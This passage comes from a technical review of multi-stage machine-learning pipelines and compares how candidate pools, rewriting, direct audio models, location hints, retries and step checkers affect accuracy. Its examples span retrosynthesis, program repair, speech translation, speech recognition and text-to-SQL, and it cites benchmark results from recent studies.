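All four pools have five or six candidates, but the balanced ones do 9 to 15 points better. The estimates assume that the second stage does as well on molecules whose true centre ranked low as on the others, which is probably optimistic.

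SemiRetro itself arranges the candidates in a probability tree and ranks each by the probability of its centre times the probability of its completion. As in the heating example, a candidate with a less probable centre can rank first if its completion is probable enough.

By default, Gao and colleagues combine three centres with four completions each and keep the best ten results. The recorded reactants are among the ten for 84.1% of molecules and in first place for 54.9%. If the stages' errors were independent, a greedy pipeline would get 50.7% right, the product of the two stages' top-1 accuracies, which is about four points lower. Some of that difference may be due to molecules that are easy for both stages.

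*RETRO SYNFLOW* generates 100 sets of reactants per molecule, 70 from the most probable centre and 30 from the second, and ranks them by frequency, so the split also weights the two centres. If the second centre is the true one and two-thirds of its runs give the right reactants, those reactants appear 20 times. They rank first only if no wrong answer appears more than 20 times among the 70 sets from the first centre, so the wrong runs must be spread over several answers. With an even split, the right reactants would appear 33 times in this case, but the first centre would get fewer runs when it is the true one. The split is the same for every molecule, whatever probabilities the first stage gives the two centres.

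With this split, the top answer was right for 60.0% of molecules, compared with 50.0% for a version that also generates 100 sets but skips the first stage. The right answer was in the top ten about equally often for both versions, at 85.3% and 85.8%. When the second stage received the true synthons, it reached 67.7% for the top answer and 87.5% for the top ten. The first stage therefore mainly helps to put the right answer first, as it did for the largest RetroDiT.

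Drawing many candidates doesn't make up for a poor first stage. *RetroGEF* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also draws 100 sets per molecule, merges equivalent ones and ranks them by frequency. This newer model beats RetroDiT on both benchmarks, but on USPTO-Full it reaches 54.3% with predicted centres, compared with 68.6% with true ones.

### Several places to fix a bug

Spreading the budget across several candidates is harder when the first stage keeps producing the same one. In *PhoenixRepair*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a bug in the web framework Django for which five parallel runs of a repair agent all edited the same wrong file. When they restricted the agent to the right location, it wrote a correct patch.

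PhoenixRepair therefore asks for five locations one after another, showing the model the earlier ones each time so that it looks elsewhere. After merging duplicates, it writes one patch for each location. It ranks the patches by the quality of the agent's tests and by how many of the project's existing tests still pass. It then drops the lower half and writes new patches for the remaining locations, using what it learned from earlier attempts. This continues until one location is left, so the budget gradually moves from exploring locations to improving patches.

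With DeepSeek-V3.2, PhoenixRepair fixed 74.4% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A version that refined patches at a single location fixed 72.2%, so the extra locations account for about 11 bugs. Without the repeated refinement, the rate was 71.4%. The agent that Jiang and colleagues built PhoenixRepair on fixed 69.4%, but PhoenixRepair costs 1.85 times as much per bug. They don't report how many bugs the original agent would fix if it ran twice and chose between its patches.

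Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, compared two methods with the same number of attempts on 177 faulty programs for short programming problems. One method used failing and passing tests, as FLACOCO does, to find the most suspicious lines, then rewrote those lines 16 times. The other wrote 16 new programs from scratch. Of the rewrites, 4.4% worked, compared with 10.1% of the new programs. For 40 of the faulty programs, only writing from scratch succeeded, and for three, only rewriting the suspicious lines did.

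The rewrites varied little. Almost half reproduced the removed lines exactly, and the method produced 0.23 distinct programs per attempt, compared with 0.83 for starting again. Rewriting a few lines takes about 22 tokens instead of 371, but even 16 rewrites fixed only 6.8% of the programs, while a single fresh attempt fixed 10.1%. This may not hold for large projects, where starting again means more than rewriting one function.

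### Translating several transcripts

In *When End-to-End is Overkill*, Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how much the choice of transcript matters for translating English speech into Chinese. They translated the speech recogniser's top five transcripts of each recording and checked which translation scored highest on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Transcript's rank in the recogniser's list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
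|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recordings where its translation was best | 45.4% | 16.7% | 14.1% | 12.1% | 11.7% |

The recogniser's first-choice transcript gives the best translation more often than the transcript at any other rank, but more than half the time the best translation comes from a lower-ranked one. In one example, the first transcript had "rays" where the speaker said "race", and a lower-ranked one had the right word.

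Translating the first transcript gave a BLEU score of 32.9, and translating the best candidate gave 36.0. It is unclear from the paper whether "best" means the transcript with the fewest errors or the one with the best translation. Either way, the choice used a reference text, so the 3.1-point gain comes from oracle selection, not from a usable system.

Min and colleagues' usable system passes five transcripts to one translation model. For each word of the translation, the model processes the transcripts separately and averages its internal results just before the last step, which adds no parameters. Its BLEU score was 36.9, compared with 36.8 for an ordinary pipeline with the same components. They then aligned the transcripts, padding them so that shared words were in the same positions, and report 37.3 after one pass through the training data. True transcripts gave 40.2, so the aligned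 system recovered about 15% of the loss from recognition errors. A single model that translated the speech directly scored 38.0.

One reason for the small gain may be that the other nineteen transcripts contain fewer than half of the words missing from the first. The first transcript contains 92.0% of the words the speaker said, the first five together contain 94.3%, and all twenty contain 95.5%.

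A different kind of system can supply good candidates that the list lacks. *KIT's Low-resource Speech Translation Systems for IWSLT2025* (2025) describes systems that translate two Arabic dialects and Bemba, a Zambian language, both through a transcript and directly from the audio. MBR selection among one system's outputs improved the translations little or not at all, but selecting from both systems' outputs together gained about 1.5 BLEU points. The direct system doesn't use the transcript, so it probably makes different mistakes.

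### Two routes to a query

Text-to-SQL systems can also generate candidates from different descriptions of the database instead of drawing more samples from one. *MCI-SQL* (2026) writes some queries from a short description and others from a complete one, then takes a majority vote on the results. By contrast, queries written from a single table selection all inherit its omissions.

In *VeriPIE*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture of two kinds of candidates, with a fixed total of 16 per question. The language model writes eight as ordinary SQL queries, in three different ways. For the other eight, it first writes a plan in numbered steps. To find the youngest singer, for example, the first step reads the names and ages, and the second sorts by age and keeps one name. A program checks that the columns exist and their types fit, and returns faulty plans to the model with an error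 message. Ordinary code then translates the plan into SQL.

| Candidates | Questions answered correctly, Spider |
|---|---|
| 16 direct queries | 68.37% |
| 16 queries from plans | 71.18% |
| 8 of each | 72.05% |

The plans clearly helped, but the evidence for mixing is weak: the mixture answered only nine more of the 1,034 questions correctly than the better single route, in one run of each system. The variants all start with 16 candidates but also differ in how much checking and repair they do. DIN-SQL, running on the same language model, answered only two fewer questions correctly than the mixture and took 12 seconds per question instead of 40.

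The mixture's advantage is greater if the user receives two answers. At least one was right for 78.43% of questions, compared with 74.66% for two complete runs of DIN-SQL. For 66 questions, therefore, the mixture had found a right query but ranked it below a wrong one.

### When final outputs are easier to judge

A system can often test a final output even when it can't test the intermediate one. *EXPEREPAIR* (2025), which describes a repair system, states that running a patch can show whether it works, whereas bug localization "lacks an automated oracle". A failed patch doesn't prove that the location was wrong, because the patch itself may be bad. Similarly, a system can run a query but not a list of columns. *SIRIUS-SQL* uses the outcome to decide how to repair a query, since an error, a timeout and an empty result suggest different problems.

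In chemistry, a separate model can predict what a set of reactants would produce. *RETRO SYNFLOW* used such predictions to choose among four generated sets at a time, in a version of its method without a first stage. The top answer was predicted to yield the target molecule for 89.4% of molecules, compared with 84.2% when the method generated the same number of sets and ranked them by frequency. Because the same kind of prediction both chose and scored the answers, the gain may include cases in which the prediction was wrong.

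Final outputs can also be easier to compare than intermediate ones. Different intermediate outputs can lead to the same answer, as the two spellings of "Qing" did, and their votes then combine. Translations rarely match word for word, but a system can still choose the one most similar to the others. In *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026), this method worked better on every measure than ranking the translations with a model trained to estimate their quality, though that model was still useful for deciding when to generate more translations.

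A trained selection model can do better than voting, though. On *XiYan-SQL*'s candidates, a majority vote answered 69.8% of the BIRD questions correctly, and a trained model did about three points better.

Judging the final output works only if the first-stage error is visible in it. The command to deactivate an object called "feet" would fail in a home controller that has a list of its devices. But "about 1600 BC" is a sensible answer to the question about the first dynasty, and nothing in it shows that the user asked about the Qing. A vote can correct this error only if enough of the other transcripts have the right word.

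Tests can also be too weak. Of the 488 faulty programs in Jha's study of code repair, 212 passed every test a user would have had and failed only hidden ones. A system that returned the first program to pass the visible tests would have accepted all 212.

Agreement between queries has a similar weakness. Jha and colleagues give the example of a request for accounts with no matching payment. One query uses `NOT IN` to find accounts whose number isn't in the payments table, and another uses `NOT EXISTS` to find accounts without a payment row. They return the same accounts as long as every payment has an account number. If one number is missing, comparing it with any account's number gives an unknown result, so the first query can leave out accounts that it should return.

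VeriPIE looks for such differences by searching for a small database on which two queries return different results. On the mixed pool, grouping by results alone gave 71.28% accuracy. Adding this search and a comparison of the queries' structure raised it to 72.05%, a gain of eight questions. Such a database shows that the two queries mean different things, but the system still has to work out which one the user wanted.

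## Trials that let the second stage correct or bypass the first

Running the second stage on every candidate rarely helps when all of them are wrong. For 72 of 100 Java bugs, the three functions FLACOCO marked as suspicious did not include the faulty one, and for most European Parliament speeches, none of Novosad's 128 transcripts was better than the greedy one. In such cases the system needs an output that the first stage never produced. The second stage can write one from the wrong candidates, go back to the original input, or use the first stage's output as a hint for its own search. The system can also discard the failed attempt and start again.

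### Rewriting the candidates

Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, trained a speech recogniser on 5.5 hours of recordings in West Frisian, a language spoken in the north of the Netherlands. They gave its five best transcripts of each test sentence to a language model, which either chose one or wrote a corrected transcript.

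Hao and colleagues used Common Voice, whose sentences come mostly from public sources such as Wikipedia, so a language model may have memorised them. They therefore also recorded four speakers reading sentences from a storybook that has no electronic version and sentences that a native speaker wrote for the study.

| Method | Word error rate, Common Voice | Word error rate, new recordings |
|---|---|---|
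| Recogniser's first transcript | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Recogniser with a simple Frisian language model | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Oracle selection from five | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.1, rewriting | 8.9% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.1 had an error rate of 12.1% when it had to choose a transcript from Common Voice's candidate lists. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* measures recovery as the ratio of the error removed to the oracle gap. Choosing scores 0.36 on this measure, while rewriting scores 1.18 on Common Voice and 2.35 on new recordings of unpublished sentences. The rewriting figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of five prompt versions, picked by their test results. Memorisation can't explain the gain, because it was larger on the unpublished sentences.

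One sentence means "There were only about twenty people at the information evening." All five transcripts left out the word for "only" (*mar*) and split the compound for "information evening" in two. GPT-5.1 corrected both mistakes when it rewrote the sentence. When it had to choose one of the transcripts instead, it picked the recogniser's first, although the third had one more word right.

How well rewriting works depends on the model's proficiency in the language. The small open model Qwen3-8B made the Common Voice transcripts slightly worse. After training on Frisian corrections, it left 97.3% of the sentences unchanged and lowered the error rate only to 13.4%.

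A corrector that edits freely also makes some correct words wrong. On Common Voice, GPT-5.1 corrected 1,751 errors, left 2,115 uncorrected and introduced 422 new ones, so about one edit in five did harm. The edits still helped overall because there were so many errors to fix. By the break-even rule, the harm from editing this freely can outweigh the corrections when there are fewer errors.

In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) measured this damage with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can process both audio and text. They had the model correct single transcripts, either its own drafts or a separate recogniser's, with and without the recording. The table gives the share of error-free transcripts in which it introduced at least one error.

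| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's transcript, text only | Recogniser's transcript, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian science texts, synthetic voices | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Without the audio, for example, Gemini changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". On the synthetic recordings, 79% of its drafts were already perfect, and correcting the drafts from text alone raised the word error rate from 2.4% to 5.2%. On real speech, some of the added errors are only spelling differences, and few of the transcripts were already error-free.

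The audio also helped Gemini correct the recogniser's errors. Given only the text "see you soon", it could not recover the doctor's word, but with the recording it wrote "seizure". The comparison isn't clean, because the text-only instructions forbade adding or deleting words. Another model, Voxtral, which rarely edits transcripts and so has little damage to avoid, did not show the pattern.

### Going back to the original input

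If the audio is available, the second stage may not need a transcript. Choi and colleagues compared two ways of turning spoken requests into structured commands: a pipeline of Whisper followed by Qwen2.5, and a direct system, the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni at the same size. They trained both systems on written requests and the matching commands, without audio, then tested them on recordings mixed with a babble of other voices. These are the results for the larger models, which have 7 billion parameters.

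| Task and measure | Pipeline, true text | Pipeline, quiet | Speech model, quiet | Pipeline, babble as loud as speech | Speech model, babble as loud as speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands, exact match | 100% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 60.2% | 65.8% |
| Home assistant, type of request | 91.2% | 82.0% | 86.0% | 26.1% | 33.3% |
| Home assistant, details such as names and dates (F₁) | 83.9 | 59.8 | 65.1 | 20.7 | 22.4 |
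| Function calls in a commercial product, exact match | 93.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 44.8% | 55.3% |

The speech model does better in every row, but it recovers only part of what the pipeline loses. In the loudest babble, it recovers 14% of the loss on smart-home commands and 21% on function calls. Much of the rest probably can't be recovered from the recording.

In one example, Whisper transcribed "Turn off the screen brightness" as "turn off this room privately". The pipeline then switched off a privacy mode, while the speech model set the brightness to zero. Jung and Choi also found that a speech model beat the pipeline at every noise level on spoken Korean questions.

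The transcript pipeline still does better in some cases, mostly with the smaller 3-billion-parameter models. With those models, it led by at most 1.4 points on function calls in quiet conditions and mild noise. It also led at every noise level on a combined score for the home-assistant requests. This is probably because a correct transcript preserves the exact wording, which the speech model can lose, as when it requested rock instead of rap.

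Choi and colleagues tested one family of models with one training run each. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, reached a less favourable conclusion about speech models. He paired Whisper with the language model inside each open speech model, so that a difference in reasoning ability would not be mistaken for a benefit of direct audio. On tasks that need only the words, such as classifying news stories by topic, these pipelines matched or beat every open speech model.

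Ultravox, one of these speech models, behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of those cases the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model. Billa also found the words of the transcript in the speech models' internal layers. A system without a visible transcript may therefore still transcribe speech internally and make the same mistakes in that step.

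Noise also hurt Billa's speech models more than the pipelines. In babble as loud as the speech, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, while a Whisper pipeline lost 2.6. Gemini went from two points ahead in quiet conditions to 5.6 behind. Choi and colleagues used a newer speech model and trained it for the task, while Billa mostly used models as published, on simpler tasks. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

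With a model that works directly from speech, developers can't swap in a better recogniser and have no transcript to check when a command goes wrong. In Choi and colleagues' test, though, the larger speech model was faster than the pipeline, taking 0.88 seconds per request compared with 1.11.

### Treating the first stage's output as a hint

A repair agent can open any file in a project, so a wrong bug location need not limit it. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, tested whether such an agent still benefits from a separate localization stage. They used 500 Python bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 854 Java bugs from Defects4J. For each set, they ran three localization methods and added the locations to the agent's instructions as suspicious places. They repeated this with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and compared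 each of the 18 combinations with the same agent working without hints.

The hints lowered the share of bugs fixed in 17 of the 18 combinations. The changes ranged from −4.5 to +0.4 percentage points, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The set of bugs fixed changed more than the total did. With hints from the method LocAgent, Gemini fixed 41 Python bugs that it had missed without them and missed 44 that it had fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 16 and lost 23. Shi and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these changes are probably random variation between runs.

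The table groups the bugs by hint quality to show where the losses come from. It covers GPT-5.6 Luna with OrcaLoca, the method with the largest loss from completely wrong hints.

| Position of the first right location in the hint | Bugs | Fixed without the hint | Fixed with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 351 | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Lower in the list | 43 | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| Not in the list | 106 | 60.4% | 48.1% |

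A correct hint about a bug's location adds almost nothing because the agent already fixes most of the bugs that the method localizes correctly. In all 18 combinations, even without a hint, those bugs were easier to fix than the others, so both stages tend to fail on the same bugs. Wrong hints do harm, as reaction centres did to RetroDiT once fewer than about 35–40% of them were correct.

However, agents often recover from a bad start. When every suggested file was wrong, the agent usually started with one of them, but it later reached a correct file in 35% to 96% of these cases, depending on the combination. Without hints, agents found a correct file for 89% to 99% of bugs. Hints mainly helped them find one sooner, by 0.1 to 2 steps on average.

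The hints also tended to increase total token use. The agent used fewer tokens on the repair itself in 16 of the 18 combinations, but with localization included, the total rose in 13, by as much as 130%.

Even knowing the correct location helps such an agent only modestly. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct file, the correct function or class, or a description of the bug's cause that another agent wrote after reading the developers' fix. They also prepared versions of the bug reports without direct clues to the location.

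| Hint | Bugs fixed, original report | Bugs fixed, clues removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| True file | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| True function or class | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Cause of the bug | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| True function or class, and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Localization helps more when the bug report contains little detail, and explaining the bug helped more than giving its location. The explanation may also reveal part of the fix, although the instructions for writing it excluded locations and repair advice.

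A model that can't search depends much more on the files it is given. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) had GPT-5-mini write patches from a prompt alone. It fixed 15 to 17 times as many bugs when the prompt included files as when it didn't.

Other studies have found that file hints help even agents. Jha cites Al Awad and Ivanov, whose agents fixed 44.7% of bugs without hints, about 49% with predicted files and 52.4% with the true ones. Hints probably help weaker agents more, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

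### Starting again

Jha compared localized edits with fresh attempts, and the fresh attempts won by 40 programs to three. A retry can succeed because it changes the right place, because a small edit is easy to get right, or simply because it is another try. To separate these explanations, Jha also included a placebo in which the models rewrote an equally long stretch of unrelated code.

Only 1.1% of these attempts worked, about a quarter of the rate for the suspicious lines, so the location seems to have had some value. Editing the suspicious lines fixed 11 programs that the placebo didn't, and the reverse happened once, but the difference wasn't significant for any single model.

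When Jha counted only the attempts that changed the program, fresh attempts still led localized edits by 11.3% to 8.5%. He also widened the edit from a median of one line to five, after which fewer than 5% of attempts reproduced the removed lines, but fresh attempts still did better. The result also held for a fourth model, Mistral-Small-24B, where fresh attempts fixed 25 programs that the edit did not, and the edit fixed none that fresh attempts missed. Gemma-4 was the exception, with no clear difference between the methods.

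The localized method could also rarely be used, because it needs a failing test, and the tests available to a user gave a usable location for only 44 of the 488 faulty programs. The comparison on 177 programs relied on a stronger set of tests that a real system would lack.

Showing a model its previous answer may make its next attempt worse. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did 6 to 7 points worse when the prompt included their own failed program than when they started afresh. Real error messages were no better than uninformative ones. The 6 to 7 point gap disappeared at 7 billion parameters. About half of the possible gain came in the first two rounds, so long series of retries were inefficient.

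Feedback worked better for programs that control robots. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) describes retries with instructions based on how the last attempt failed, such as gripping an object at its centre after a failed grasp. Across 354 failures, the success rate of these retries was 18.1 percentage points higher than that of fresh attempts without such instructions. But feedback from a different run of the same task worked almost as well, so the model may have benefited from general knowledge about the task rather than a diagnosis of its own mistake. The instruction to grip the centre did harm when the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim.

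Starting again also discards any correct work. Jha cites a study of multi-agent systems by Luan and colleagues, in which returning to the point where a symptom appeared and continuing from there repaired 20% of 536 failures, while rerunning without guidance repaired 7%. These runs are much longer than runs that write a single function, so restarting discards more correct work. Restarting also doesn't help if the first stage makes the same mistake every time, as in the Django bug where five parallel runs edited the same wrong file.

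### Searching for the missing column

A system can also keep the first stage's output and look only for what is missing. AutoLink, the text-to-SQL system of Wang and colleagues, does this without ever putting the whole database description in the prompt. It starts from the table names and the columns whose descriptions are most similar to the question. A language model then works for up to ten turns, in which it can

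- run small queries that list a table's columns or show sample values,
- describe a column that seems to be missing and search for the three closest matches,
- try a complete query to see whether the database reports an error.

It adds what it finds to the selection and stops when it judges that it has enough. For Amy Firth's question, it might notice that nothing selected so far connects people to places, then list the columns of `member` and find `zip`.

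On Spider 2.0-Lite, AutoLink passed on an average of 159 columns, which included every needed column for 91.2% of questions. A plain similarity search that returned 154 columns included them all for only 43.6%. When AutoLink started from five columns instead of 100, it still reached 79.2%. Removing the search for described columns had the largest effect, lowering the 91.2% to 84.5%, while removing the trial queries lowered it by only 1.6 points. A trial query reveals a missing column only if it fails, and many queries with a missing column run without an error.

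AutoLink's selections improved much more than the accuracy of the final queries. On Spider 2.0-Lite, AutoLink answered 34.9% of questions correctly with the model DeepSeek-R1. LinkAlign answered 33.1% with the same model, although its selections were complete for only 36.4% of questions when Wang and colleagues measured them with DeepSeek-V3. If AutoLink's recall and accuracy figures cover the same questions, at least 86% of its failures on Spider 2.0-Lite came after a complete selection. On BIRD, AutoLink's selections were complete for 97.4% of questions and those of CHESS for 89.7%, yet with the same query writer their accuracies were 68.7% and 68.3%. AutoLink passes on about 36 columns per question on BIRD and CHESS fewer than five, so the extra columns may offset part of the benefit of more complete selections.

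The repeated search starts with a small part of the description, so it used fewer tokens per question on Spider 2.0-Lite (21,200) than the methods that process the full description (29,200 to 171,900).

### Checking each step

AutoLink determines when its selection is complete. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a separate checker for systems that answer a question through several searches, where a bad early search can cause errors in every later step. The checker judges whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. They trained it on 31,728 sample runs that a larger model had labelled step by step.

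During training, the checker scores alternative next steps, and the answering model learns to prefer the higher-scoring one. After training, the answering model runs alone, so the checker adds no computation per question.

Across five sets of questions, PRO-Step's answers matched the reference exactly 34.5% of the time on average. The same training without the checker's scores gave 32.7%, and Search-R1, which learns only from whether the final answer is right, reached 32.0%. Kim and colleagues also looked at questions where the first search missed the needed passage and a later one found it. On one set, PRO-Step answered 52.8% of these correctly and Search-R1 47.4%, but on the hardest set the two were practically equal. This comparison is only approximate because the systems failed their first searches on different questions.

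The checker also reduced the share of right answers that had at least one flawed search or reasoning step, from 40.3% for the model trained without it to 26.8% for PRO-Step. The labels are least reliable for pure reasoning steps. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with them on 91% of answers but only 56% of those steps.

Kim and colleagues also tried to use the checker to repair failed runs. For 1,456 questions the model got wrong, they put the checker's criticism into the prompt and had the original, untrained model continue from the last sound step. After they added the new runs to the training data, the share of exact answers fell from 34.5% to 23.8%, although the training statistics had improved.

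Kim and colleagues think this happened because the regenerated steps were full of remarks about the criticism, so the model learned to write as if it had received comments, which it doesn't receive in use. The filter on the new data compared only the final answers, so it didn't catch the remarks. This failure concerns training on regenerated runs. Kim and colleagues didn't test a system that keeps the checker running and restarts from the flawed step while it answers.
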